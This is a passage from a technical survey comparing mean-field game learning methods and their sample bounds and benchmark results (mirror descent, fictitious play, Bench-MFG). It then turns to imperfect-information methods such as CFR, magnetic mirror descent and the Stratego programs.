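After about log(1/ε) rounds, or ε^(−2) time steps in total up to logarithmic factors, the expected distance from the final policy to the regularised equilibrium policy is at most ε plus an error of order 1/√N. The simulation never restarts, since each round begins from the agents' states at the end of the previous one.

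Learning from one trajectory requires every action to have probability at least p > 0, which a suitable bonus ensures. It also requires that, after a fixed number of steps, an agent be in any given state with probability at least δ > 0. The speed of the TD updates depends on the constant (1 − γ) · δ · p. With 100 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, this constant is at most 0.0002, so the factor in front of ε^(−2) can be very large.

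In the independent version, every agent learns its own Q-values and policy from its own moves and rewards. The agents only have to agree on the number of rounds. Because their samples differ, their policies diverge. Each agent therefore evaluates its policy against a population that no longer follows it. Later rounds can amplify this error, so the evaluations have to be more accurate. This raises the total to about ε^(−2−a) time steps, where a depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough. Yardim and colleagues suggest that the extra samples may be an artefact of their proof.

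### Comparing the sample counts

Yardim and colleagues compare their sample complexity of ε^(−2) with ε^(−4) for a method by Zaman and colleagues and ε^(−4|A|) for one by Anahtarci and colleagues, where |A| is the number of actions. With five actions and ε = 0.1, these rates give 100, 10,000 and 10²⁰ samples, ignoring constants.

The three methods have different access to the game. The method of Anahtarci and colleagues can query an oracle for any population and computes a best response for each one. The method of Zaman and colleagues follows a single trajectory but can adjust the population directly. Policy mirror ascent gets the lowest count with the least access, which strengthens its result.

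The ε^(−2) figure also looks better than it is because all three methods seek the stationary equilibrium of a regularised game and need strong smoothness assumptions. In the two-bar game with λ = ½, a learner could drive ε to zero and still have an exploitability of 0.064. Yardim and colleagues leave open whether periodically replacing the reference policy would remove the bias from regularisation in stationary games.

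The units can also differ. Yardim and colleagues' 2024 paper on when mean-field games are tractable lists these sample counts beside log(1/ε) iterations for Cui and Koeppl's method and a rate in continuous learning time for fictitious play. An iteration count assumes the values are known exactly. Policy mirror ascent also needs only about log(1/ε) rounds, but it uses nearly all of its samples to estimate the values within each round.

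### Monotone games without contraction

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for monotone games with a finite horizon, where transitions do not depend on the crowd. The N players need not be identical. The method treats them as one population with averaged rewards and transitions, and it never builds a model of that population. Each round estimates the Q-function by TD learning from about ε^(−2) episodes, takes one mirror-descent step with an entropy bonus of weight λ, and mixes in a little of the uniform policy. After about ε^(−4) rounds, the average of all the policies has an exploitability of order

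(ε + 1/√N + d)/λ + λ,

where d measures how much the players differ. A plain average is acceptable here because the bonus draws the policies towards a single regularised equilibrium.

The total is ε^(−6) episodes, but the formula divides ε by λ. To bring the exploitability itself down to δ with identical players, λ must be about δ and ε about δ². If the hidden constants do not depend on λ, that takes δ^(−12) episodes and about δ^(−4) players. For δ = 0.1, that is 10¹² episodes and 10,000 players, before constants.

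Sharing one policy among agents also saves computation. In tests with 1,000 and 2,000 agents, learning was 60% faster than with a separate policy for each agent, and the separate policies had difficulty converging.

Hu and Zhang (2024), in *MF-OML*, take projected steps on the occupation measure ρ, as Aydın and colleagues do, but use an extra crowding penalty λρ instead of an anchor:

ρ^(k+1) = Proj_K[ρ^k − α · (F(ρ^k) + λρ^k)],

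where F(ρ) is again the list of negative rewards. No step evaluates a policy or asks explicitly for a best response. The projection is a quadratic program, however, and one of the solvers they suggest, Frank-Wolfe, solves a single-player decision problem at every step.

With a known model, the method needs about ε^(−2) · log(1/ε) rounds in monotone games. If the monotonicity sum is at most −c times the squared distance between the two crowds, the method needs no penalty and only about log(1/ε) rounds. However, each round is only guaranteed to multiply the distance to equilibrium by at most √(1 − κ), where κ = c²/(2L_r²S²A²), L_r is the rate at which rewards change with the crowd, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 5 actions and c = L_r, this guarantees only that the distance halves within about 693,000 rounds.

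When the model is unknown, the algorithm collects k³ episodes in round k. In each episode, a randomly chosen agent plays uniformly random actions while the others follow the current policy. The algorithm estimates transition probabilities from the data of all rounds, but it estimates rewards from the current round only, because rewards change with the distribution of agents. In strongly monotone games, exploitability after K rounds is of order 1/K, plus an error due to the finite number of players. Since K rounds use about K⁴/4 episodes, reducing the 1/K term to ε takes about ε^(−4) episodes. In games that are monotone but not strongly monotone, the guarantee requires about ε^(−12) episodes and ε^(−6) players.

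| Method | Games | What ε measures | Samples, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy mirror ascent, shared policy | Stationary, smooth and heavily regularised | Distance to the regularised equilibrium | ε^(−2) time steps |
| Policy mirror ascent, independent agents | The same | The same | ε^(−2−a) time steps |
| Mirror descent with TD learning | Monotone, finite horizon | Exploitability in the original game | ε^(−12) episodes |
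| MF-OML | Strongly monotone, finite horizon | Average exploitability during learning | ε^(−4) episodes |
| MF-OML | Monotone, finite horizon | Average exploitability during learning | ε^(−12) episodes |

A method that uses few samples may still need a lot of computation. Huang, He and Krause (2024) argue that learning a model of a mean-field game is no harder, in terms of samples, than learning one for a single agent. They assume a finite list of candidate models that contains the true one. In each round, their method collects data and discards at least half of the remaining candidates, so a million candidates take about 20 rounds. The method doesn't need monotonicity, but it has to compute equilibria of candidate games, which is PPAD-complete in general.

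### How errors build up

Elie and colleagues study errors in fictitious play for monotone games in which players control their movement exactly. Let ℓ_i be the reward that the learned reply in round i loses compared with the true best response. One of their two bounds on the exploitability after n rounds contains the plain average of the ℓ_i, so the effect of an isolated error shrinks as n grows. The same bound also contains the average distance between the populations that the learned replies and the true best responses produce. Learning algorithms rarely control this distance, because two policies with almost the same reward can produce different populations.

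The other bound avoids that distance and only requires successive replies to produce similar populations. In exchange, it weights each error by its round number:

Σ_i (i + 1)/n · ℓ_i.

Like the bound of Magnino and colleagues, this sum grows with the number of rounds if every reply loses the same amount, so it guarantees convergence only if ℓ_n shrinks faster than 1/n. Suppose replies change gradually, so that about 1/ε rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Each reply then has to be accurate to about ε², which takes speedy Q-learning ε^(−4) steps per reply and ε^(−5) in total. If the errors averaged out, ε^(−3) steps in total would be enough.

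The growing bound is too loose in the two-bar game. If each reply may earn up to 0.02 less than the best one, it can send the crowd to the wrong bar only while the payoffs differ by at most 0.02. The average therefore moves no further than about m = 0.66, where exploitability is 0.013. Mirror descent reached the same point with a constant error of the same size in A's payoff.

Random errors affect the two methods differently. Suppose the estimated payoff difference between the bars has an unbiased random error with standard deviation 0.1 in each round. Fictitious play sends the whole crowd to the bar that looks better, so the average share at A must approach the probability that A looks better. At m = 0.65 the payoffs are equal and A would look better only half the time, so the average settles at 0.633 instead, with an exploitability of 0.012. Only more samples per round can reduce this exploitability,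 not more rounds.

Mirror descent adds the errors to its totals, where they cancel over time. The average share at A stays at 0.65, but the current share fluctuates around it. With α = 1, the current share has a standard deviation of 0.027 and the average exploitability is 0.023, higher than for fictitious play. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.008 and the average exploitability is 0.006. The smaller step reduces the variance about 13-fold but needs about 13 times as many rounds to remove an initial error. Many rough evaluations therefore use about as many samples in total as a few accurate ones.

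Sampling errors also weaken guarantees for the final policy. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (2025) covers a method that improves the policy in steps of limited size. If values are exact, each step provably improves on the previous policy against a fixed population. Sampling errors remove this guarantee, so the bound applies to a uniform mixture of all the policies rather than to the final one.

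A contractive update shrinks distances by a factor q < 1, so old errors fade geometrically. If imperfect evaluation shifts the new policy by at most s in every round, the total shift is at most s/(1 − q). The MF-OML bound has the same form, but it amplifies some errors much more than others. In strongly monotone games, a constant reward error e shifts the occupation measure by at most about 2e/c, because the step size α scales the error down. Errors in the transition probabilities change the projection, and α does not scale them. The bound multiplies their effect by up to 2/κ, which is a million in the example with 100 states and 5 actions.

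## Experiments on mean-field games

Guarantees with constants in the millions are little help in choosing a method, so the choice rests largely on experiments. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that online mirror descent outperformed fictitious play in nearly every game they tried. But in a 2026 benchmark, mirror descent did well on several hand-built games and was among the weakest methods on randomly generated ones.

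### Games with billions of states

In 2021, Perolat and colleagues compared mirror descent with fictitious play and with a damped version of it, in which the weight of the newest reply stays constant. All the methods had exact transition probabilities and rewards. The experiments covered four kinds of game:

- Randomly generated games with 10 or 20 actions, each leading to one random next state. The reward is a random number plus −log μ(x), which is higher where fewer people are.
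- The evacuation of a building with 20 floors of 200 × 200 squares and staircases in two opposite corners of each floor. People have 10,000 time steps and earn 10 per step on the ground floor, plus the same crowding term.
- A crowd that follows a target on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 squares. Every 200 steps the target moves towards a random corner, five times in all.
- Several populations that chase each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, while avoiding crowds of their own kind.

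| Game | States | State-action pairs | Memory, mirror descent | Memory, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 2,000 to 20,000 | 20,000 to 400,000 | 84 to 229 KB | 168 to 458 KB |
| Building | 8 × 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.21 TB | 0.42 TB |
| Moving target | 2.73 × 10¹¹ | 1.09 × 10¹² | 5 TB | 10 TB |
| Chase, medium | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.93 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Chase, large | 8 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 73 GB | 146 GB |

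The state counts include every combination of position, time step and history of random events. The target has one possible history before its first move, four after it, 16 after the second, and so on up to 1,024, for a total of 1,365. Multiplying this by a million squares and 200 time steps gives 2.73 × 10¹¹ states.

Fictitious play needs twice as much memory as mirror descent if it stores its latest reply as a full table of action probabilities. But a deterministic reply needs only one number per state, the index of its action. With the building's seven actions, fictitious play would then store ten numbers per state, 25% more than the eight for mirror descent.

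In the random games, mirror descent with a well-chosen step size converged faster than both versions of fictitious play. All the methods slowed down in larger games, but mirror descent slowed much less. It was also faster in the building, where people spread out over many routes, and in a chase among four populations. In the moving-target experiment, Perolat and colleagues showed that mirror descent produces a crowd that follows the target at full size, but they compared it with fictitious play only on a smaller version.

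The plots for the building may understate how well fictitious play performs. According to the caption, its weight on the newest best response in round t was 10⁻⁵/(2 + t), whereas ordinary fictitious play uses about 1/t. At that weight, the starting policy still makes up more than 99.98% of the average after a million rounds. The damped version used a constant weight of 0.001, which replaces 63% of the average in 1,000 rounds. In the chase, the settings were 10⁻³ for ordinary fictitious play and 10⁻⁵ for the damped version. Perolat and colleagues also tried other weights and describe mirror descent as consistently faster, but these curves are weak evidence of how much faster it is.

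Mirror descent's step size varied widely between games. A step size of 0.1 worked on the random games, but the plots for the chase use 0.00001, so reusing 0.1 there would make the steps 10,000 times too large.

All of these games also fit the conditions of mirror descent's convergence theorem. Their transitions don't depend on the population distribution, and every reward includes a −log μ(x) term, which lowers the reward as state x becomes more crowded.

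### Neural networks on smaller games

In 2022, Laurière and colleagues compared deep mirror descent (D-MOMD) and deep fictitious play (D-AFP) with neural versions of fixed-point iteration, policy iteration and Boltzmann iteration. They always used the exact population distribution, so that any differences came from learning the values and policies.

| Game | Positions | Time steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
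| Epidemic | 2 | 50 | Only D-MOMD and D-AFP reduced exploitability |
| Linear-quadratic game | 100 | 10 | D-MOMD and D-AFP ahead of the other three |
| Spreading out in four rooms | 10 × 10 | 40 | D-MOMD and D-AFP ahead of the other three |
| Maze with congestion | 20 × 20 | 100 | D-MOMD ahead of all the others |
| Three populations chasing each other | 5 × 5 | 10 | D-MOMD first, D-AFP second |

The curves show each method's best run after a sweep over its settings, so a first attempt without careful tuning may do much worse. The games are also small enough to solve with tables, which makes it possible to compute exact best responses and therefore exact exploitability. The maze has 40,000 combinations of position and time step, about seven million times fewer than the moving-target game.

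Two of the games fall outside mirror descent's convergence theorem. In the epidemic, people who go out catch the disease with a probability of 0.81 times the infected share of the population, so the transitions depend on the crowd. In the linear-quadratic game, the reward includes −(κ/2)(m − x)² with κ = 0.5, where x is the player's own position and m is the average position. For two crowds with the same average action, the monotonicity sum at each time step comes to

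κ · (m − m′)²,

which is positive whenever their average positions differ. The game is therefore not monotone. Exact mirror descent with tables still reached an exploitability of 10⁻¹² there. Its poor results on the random games of 2026 therefore cannot come simply from the absence of a guarantee.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared deep mirror descent and deep fictitious play again, using the best settings they found for each method and averaging over five runs. When the population always started from the same distribution, every method did well in the games where agents spread out. The methods differed much more when there were several starting distributions. In that setting, among the policies that take the population as an input, mirror descent converged faster than fictitious play. Wu and colleagues say this is likely due to its constant update rate and implicit regularisation, but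 they did not test that explanation separately.

### Bench-MFG

Magnino and colleagues built Bench-MFG because earlier researchers had mostly tested methods on a few games of their own choice. All its games are stationary, so the population has to stay constant over time, and players discount future rewards. The solvers know the transition probabilities and rewards. Eight hand-built games represent different kinds of interaction:

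| Game | Interaction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | None | 7 squares |
| Coordination | Contractive, because switching costs too much | 2 states |
| Beach bar | Crowding lowers the reward | 7 squares |
| Two beach bars | Crowding raises the reward | 7 squares |
| Four rooms | Potential game in which crowding lowers the reward | 11 × 11 squares |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Cyclic | 3 states |
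| Epidemic | Infection risk depends on the crowd | 2 states |
| Kinetic congestion | Crowded squares block entry | 5 × 5 squares |

In the congestion game, people head for a corner square, but nobody can enter a square that already holds 18% of the population.

The benchmark also includes particle swarm optimisation, which searches directly for a policy with low exploitability. It keeps many candidate policies and moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best policy found by any candidate. It measures every candidate's exploitability at each step, so the amount of computation grows with the number of candidates.

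For each hand-built game, Magnino and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average final exploitability over four random seeds. They report that mirror descent typically reached the lowest exploitability, especially in cyclic games, but was very sensitive to its settings. Fictitious play often converged in non-monotone games, where no theorem guarantees convergence. In their plots of the best model for each game, the method shown is mirror descent for the beach bar and the four rooms, particle swarm optimisation for the epidemic, and Boltzmann policy iteration for rock-paper-scissors and congestion.

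Boltzmann policy iteration has no bias in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium is an even split, which is also the softmax of three equal values. Mirror descent's good score is more surprising, because in theory its policy circles or spirals around the even split. A small step makes the spiral very slow. In the one-shot version of the game with α = 0.01, a small error grows by less than 2% in 1,000 rounds. If a run starts close to an even split, its low final exploitability may be due more to the starting point than to convergence.

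### Random games with crowd-dependent transitions

Magnino and colleagues also generated games at random, ten for each of four types. In every game, the crowd affects both transitions and rewards through random coefficients. An additive effect adds a crowd-dependent amount to the base value, and a multiplicative effect scales the base value. The games with 5 states have 5 actions and multiplicative rewards, while those with 25 states have 10 actions and additive rewards. The table gives the average final exploitability.

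| Method | 5 states, additive transitions | 5 states, multiplicative transitions | 25 states, additive transitions | 25 states, multiplicative transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.00095 | 0.00021 |
| Damped fixed-point iteration | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.00085 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.00033 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
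| Policy iteration with an averaged population | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.00098 | 0.00029 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

In the 25-state games with additive transitions, mirror descent's exploitability was about 1,500 times that of fixed-point iteration, the simplest method in the comparison. Particle swarm optimisation was the best method in the first column and the worst in the last two. A policy has 25 entries in the small games and 250 in the large ones, which makes direct search much harder. Magnino and colleagues recommend fictitious play, mirror descent and particle swarm optimisation as standard baselines, but their results on random games support only fictitious play.

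The standard deviations show whether a method failed on a few games or on all of them. The standard deviation of ten non-negative numbers is at most three times their mean, and it reaches that limit only if nine of them are zero. For the 5-state games with multiplicative transitions, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 3.00 for fixed-point iteration, its damped version and both greedy forms of policy iteration. Each of these methods therefore solved nine of the ten games almost exactly and failed on one.

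Mirror descent's failures were spread much more evenly across games, so a few bad games cannot explain them. In the same class, its mean exploitability was 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so it can have solved at most one of the ten games. In the 25-state games, the figures imply an exploitability of at least 0.25 in every game with additive transitions and at least 0.1 in every game with multiplicative ones.

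### Possible reasons for the reversal

The change from finite-horizon to stationary games probably plays a limited part. It does break the convergence proof, even if the transitions ignore the crowd. The proof tracks a divergence H from the equilibrium policy, and in a stationary game with discount factor γ the rate of change of H acquires the extra term

(1 − γ) · Σ_x (μ*(x) − μ^π(x)) · V^π(x),

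where μ* is the equilibrium population and V^π(x) is the value of following π from state x when everybody plays π. This term can be positive, so H need not fall. But the hand-built games are stationary too, and mirror descent gave the best result in two of them.

Crowd-dependent transitions are a more serious difference from the 2021 random games. Also, because the coefficients are random, crowding need not lower the reward. Neither mirror descent nor fictitious play has a guarantee in such games. Every random game in the benchmark has crowd-dependent transitions, so the results cannot isolate their effect. Fictitious play handled them in the 25-state games, and deep mirror descent did so in the 2022 epidemic experiment.

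The results show that most of these games have equilibria that are pure, meaning that players choose a single action in each state, or nearly pure. Fixed-point iteration always returns a pure policy, and its exploitability was at most 0.0095 in every 25-state game with additive transitions. Pure equilibria suit methods that pick the best action outright. In the random games of 2021, by contrast, the −log μ(x) term encouraged the crowd to spread out.

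A softmax never puts all its weight on one action, and an identity in Guo and Laurière gives the cost of this. Applied to the population that π produces, it states that

E(π) = Σ_n Σ_x,a μₙ(x) · πₙ(a | x) · [max_b Qₙ*(x, b) − Qₙ*(x, a)].

Exploitability is the total loss from worse actions, weighted by how often players take them. In a stationary game, it equals the loss in a single time step multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

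For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and in every state one action out of ten is best and the others are 0.3 worse. A player who puts 48% of the probability on the nine worse actions has an exploitability of 0.48 · 0.3 · 10 = 1.44. Mirror descent with α = 0.01 reaches this point after about 760 rounds. By 3,000 rounds its exploitability has fallen to 0.003, because it sums Q-values over rounds and the best action's lead keeps growing. Boltzmann policy iteration with a temperature of 0.1 stays at 0.93 however long it runs, because it uses only the latest Q-values.

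Softmax policies therefore explain Boltzmann policy iteration's failure well. A softmax method failed in the same way in Cui and Koeppl's taxi game. For mirror descent, this explanation is sufficient only if the step was too small or the run too short, because its policy should eventually become sharper than that of any method with a fixed temperature. Yet mirror descent finished behind Boltzmann policy iteration in all four classes.

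Mirror descent may have struggled on the 25-state games because its steps were too small. Overshooting is a less likely cause, because with a very large step mirror descent plays the action with the highest cumulative value, which resembles policy iteration, and policy iteration solved these games to within about 0.003. In the 5-state games with additive transitions, however, greedy methods also failed, and the population may really cycle.

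Tuning may also have affected the results. Magnino and colleagues describe choosing the best settings for each hand-built game, but mention no such choice for the random ones. If mirror descent used a single step size throughout, it would have suffered more than the other methods because it is sensitive to that setting. Fixed-point iteration and policy iteration have no step size. The written description does not list the step sizes in the sweep or the number of rounds, so the effect of tuning remains unclear.

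The pseudocode in the appendix contains another possible handicap. It gives the first Q-function a weight of one in the running total and each later Q-function a weight of α. At α = 0.01, the evaluation of the random starting policy counts as much as 100 later rounds combined, which would delay learning but not prevent it.

One could distinguish between these explanations by replacing mirror descent's final policy with its most probable action in each state and measuring exploitability again. If exploitability fell to nearly zero, the method had found the right actions and needed only more rounds or a larger step. If it stayed high, the totals favoured the wrong actions, and the crowd's effect on the game would be the more likely cause.

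The random games also fail a check that the benchmark itself recommends. Magnino and colleagues advise researchers to run fixed-point iteration first, because a game that it solves in a few rounds does not need a more complex method. It solved nearly all the 25-state games, so they are a weak test of how the other methods handle hard interactions. The benchmark does not include finite-horizon games, large state spaces or learning from samples, the settings in which mirror descent had its earlier successes.

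### Equal exploitability, different equilibria

Exploitability measures how close a policy is to some equilibrium, but not which one. In the game with two beach bars, for example, exploitability is zero whether the whole crowd gathers at one bar or the other, so two methods with the same score may have reached different equilibria. The bars are mirror images, so the players earn the same in either case.

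Equilibria can also differ in quality. In one game, squares 0 to 6 lie in a row, with bars at squares 2 and 4. A player loses 0.5 for moving and 15 for each square of distance from the nearest bar, and gains 60 times the share of the crowd on their own square. Magnino and colleagues state that such a game has exactly two equilibria, with everyone at one bar or everyone at the other. However, if players' moves have no randomness, the whole crowd gathering on any one of the seven squares is an equilibrium.

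| Square where everyone stands | Reward per step | Reward at an empty bar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 (a bar) | 60 | 0 |
| 1, 3 or 5 (next to a bar) | 45 | 0 |
| 0 or 6 (the ends) | 30 | 0 |

No single person gains by moving away from the others, because an empty bar gives no reward. Exploitability is therefore zero in all seven cases, although people at the ends receive half the reward of people at a bar. A method that reached an end square would score as well in the benchmark as one that reached a bar.

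Small details can determine which of the two bars the crowd favors. If mirror descent starts with a uniform policy and an evenly spread crowd, every update treats left and right alike, so the crowd stays symmetric and neither bar draws more people. The random starting policies in the benchmark break this symmetry. Best-response methods can break it without randomness, because the solver in the appendix resolves ties by taking the first action in its list, a step to the left.

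The problem does not arise in strictly monotone games, which have only one equilibrium population. It matters in games where players prefer to be near others, and in games whose transitions depend on the population, where a single equilibrium is not guaranteed. A comparison on those games needs runs of each method from several starting points, and should report the population, average reward and exploitability that each run reached.

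## Games with two or a few players

In a mean-field game, one player cannot change what the others face. In two-player poker, each player's policy changes the other's rewards. Each player also holds cards the other cannot see, so what a player sees can fit several situations. An information state is everything a player knows when choosing an action, and a policy gives the action probabilities in each information state. Fictitious play needs little change to handle hidden information, but mirror descent has to sum a different quantity.

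### Weighting values by how often a situation arises

Kuhn poker, a small game that Harold Kuhn published around 1950, illustrates the problem. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player holds the queen and does not bet. The second player, who is equally likely to hold the king or the jack, may then bet one more chip. The first player can fold and lose 1 chip, or call, which wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king.

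Suppose the second player always bets with the king, and also bluffs with the jack in two learning rounds out of every five.

| Second player bets with | Rounds out of five | Chance of facing a bet | Q-value of calling | Q-value of folding | Difference | Difference times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and jack | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| King only | 3 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

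If the first player adds up ordinary Q-values, folding gains a lead of 1 every five rounds, and a softmax of the totals moves towards always folding. But calling is better, because two in seven of the bets over those rounds come from a jack, so calling loses 6/7 of a chip on average and folding loses 1. Always folding loses 0.1 chips more per deal than always calling, however long learning continues. The regret bound for mirror descent in one-shot games fails here.

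The ordinary totals are wrong because they give equal weight to rounds in which the player often faces a bet and rounds in which the player rarely does. Multiplying each difference by the chance of facing a bet gives calling a lead of 0.5 every five rounds. The weighted totals favour calling whenever the second player bluffs in more than a third of the rounds, which is the true break-even rate, whereas the ordinary totals favour it only above one half.

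These weighted values are counterfactual values. For information state s, let β(s) be the probability that chance and the opponents lead the game to s if the player does everything possible to get there. The counterfactual value of action a is β(s) · Q(s, a). The reason for the weight is an identity that holds for any fixed policy π′. If J^k(π) is the payoff of π against the opponents of round k, then

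J^k(π′) − J^k(π^k) = Σ_s ρ′(s) · β^k(s) · Σ_a π′(a | s) · [Q^k(s, a) − V^k(s)],

where ρ′(s) is the probability that the choices of π′ itself lead towards s, and V^k(s) is the value of the current policy there. The factor ρ′(s) is the same in every round, but β^k(s) changes with the opponents. Adding up the rounds therefore leaves a total of β^k · Q^k in each information state. In a mean-field game whose transitions ignore the crowd, β never changes, so ordinary Q-functions are enough. The opponents in poker act like transitions that depend on the crowd.

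Martin Zinkevich and colleagues built counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) on this decomposition in 2007. CFR runs a separate learner in every information state, feeds it counterfactual values, and averages the resulting policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the average converges to an equilibrium.

Best-response methods avoid the problem. Fictitious play draws one past opponent at random before each game and learns a reply to that fixed mixture. In the Kuhn example, two bets in seven come from a jack without correction, and ordinary Q-learning learns that calling is better.

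The weights also matter less once the opponents' policies settle. If the second player bluffed with the jack 40% of the time in every round, the ordinary Q-values would be −0.857 for calling and −1 for folding, and calling would have the higher total with or without the weights. This helps explain why several later methods use ordinary Q-values successfully, since they add regularisation, which makes the policies settle.

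### Neural replicator dynamics

Mirror descent entered this field partly as a repair to policy-gradient methods, which train a policy network directly by making better-than-average actions more likely. Let u(a) be the value of action a and ū the average value under the current policy. With a table and a softmax, the two updates are

policy gradient: y(a) ← y(a) + α · π(a) · [u(a) − ū]

neural replicator dynamics: y(a) ← y(a) + α · [u(a) − ū].

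*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) removed the factor π(a) from the policy gradient. The resulting update is mirror descent, because subtracting the same ū from every total does not change the softmax. The factor slows learning when an abandoned action becomes good again. If the action has probability 0.001 and is now better than average by 1, the policy gradient raises its total by 0.001α per round, while the update without the factor raises it by α.

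Hennes and colleagues compared mirror descent with the policy gradient in matching pennies, against an opponent who showed heads for 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. As the number of rounds T grew, mirror descent's regret stayed nearly constant, while the policy gradient's grew roughly like √T. When they added a third action that always loses, the policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to T.

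With the weight β(s) in front of the bracket, the update is exactly CFR with a softmax learner in each information state. A player's regret after T rounds is then at most

|S| · Δ · √(2T · ln |A|),

where |S| is the number of the player's information states, Δ the range of payoffs and |A| the largest number of actions. In Kuhn poker, with six information states per player, payoffs from −2 to 2 and two actions, the bound is about 28√T. It guarantees an average regret of 0.01 chips only after about eight million rounds.

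The guarantee applies to the average policy, which is hard to represent with a neural network. In their neural experiments, Hennes and colleagues instead added an entropy term to the action values so that the current policy would converge. They trained on Kuhn poker, the larger Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and periodically reversed the sign of all rewards to test how well the methods adapted. The corrected update learned faster than the policy gradient in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium. The experiments did not include a best-response method.

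### Regularised Nash dynamics

Regularisation became the main tool for getting a usable current policy, since plain mirror descent circles in zero-sum games. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) is the moving-reference method from the section on regularised games, adapted to two players. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its loop:

1. Change the rewards, so that each player pays for deviating from a reference policy.
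2. Run replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of softmax mirror descent, on the changed game until the policies stop moving.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat.

Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that the penalty in step 1 keeps the game zero-sum. If step 2 finds each solution exactly, the solutions lead to an equilibrium of the original game, as with the exact proximal-point method.

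DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, runs this loop with a neural network and uses neural replicator dynamics for step 2. Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the game has about 10^535 possible states. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among the players on the Gravon online platform.

### Magnetic mirror descent

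Magnetic mirror descent puts the pull towards a reference policy into the update itself. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, define the new policy as the one that maximises

⟨π, q⟩ − λ · KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/α) · KL(π ‖ π^k),

where q lists the current action values and ρ is the reference, which they call the magnet. The terms have different jobs:

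- ⟨π, q⟩ favours actions with high values under current play.
- λ · KL(π ‖ ρ) pulls the policy towards the magnet, which stops it from circling.
- (1/α) · KL(π ‖ π^k) limits how far one update can move.

Setting the derivative to the same constant for every action gives

(λ + 1/α) · log π(a) = q(a) + λ · log ρ(a) + (1/α) · log π^k(a) + constant,

and therefore

π^(k+1)(a) ∝ [π^k(a) · ρ(a)^(λα) · exp(α · q(a))]^(1/(1+λα)).

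With λ = 0, the update is plain mirror descent. As α goes to infinity, it approaches a softmax of the latest values at temperature λ, multiplied by the magnet. In a one-shot game, it is the same as the regularised mirror descent of Isobe and colleagues with step size α/(1 + λα).

Matching pennies shows how λ and α depend on each other. Near the even split with a uniform magnet, each simultaneous update multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by

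(1 + α²)/(1 + λα)².

Without the magnet, the factor is 1 + α², and plain mirror descent spirals outward. With the magnet and α = 0.5, the factor is 1.13 for λ = 0.1, so the iterates still spiral outward, and 0.99 for λ = 0.25, so they converge slowly. The largest stable step is 2λ/(1 − λ²), so halving the regularisation λ roughly halves it. Sokota and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, the divergence shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + λα per update if α ≤ λ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. In this example, with α = λ = 0.25, the divergence shrinks by exactly that factor, or about 6% per update.

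With a fixed magnet, the method settles at a regularised equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues tried two ways to remove this bias. One version lowers λ and α over time, and the other lets the magnet trail behind the current policy. In small tabular games, both performed about as well as CFR or better, though the variant CFR+ remained the best. In Leduc poker, their method reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 for an earlier regularised method.

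The proof for games with several moves applies to policies in sequence form, which lists the probability of each sequence of a player's own actions. Practitioners instead apply the update at each information state, using ordinary action values. That version also converged in the four small games that Sokota and colleagues tried, but they had no proof for it.

Ordinary values are easier to estimate from sampled games than counterfactual values. To estimate counterfactual values, a player must divide the payoffs it observes at an information state by the probability that its own choices lead there. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, and a neural network has trouble fitting such large numbers. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) avoids this correction by using trajectory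 Q-values, which weight each Q-value by the probability that all players' choices, including the player's own, lead the game to that state. Ordinary sampled play applies this weight automatically.

Their method uses smaller steps early in the game than late in it, so that the chance of reaching later decisions changes slowly while the players learn to make them. They prove best-iterate convergence to a regularised equilibrium, meaning that at least one policy produced during training is close to it. Finding that policy still requires measuring exploitability.

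The Stratego program Ataraxos is a large-scale example of coupling λ and α. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained it with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then reduced both together. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the program beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos also searches during play, using a second network that predicts the hidden pieces, so the result does not measure the learning rule alone.

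### Neural fictitious self-play and deep PSRO

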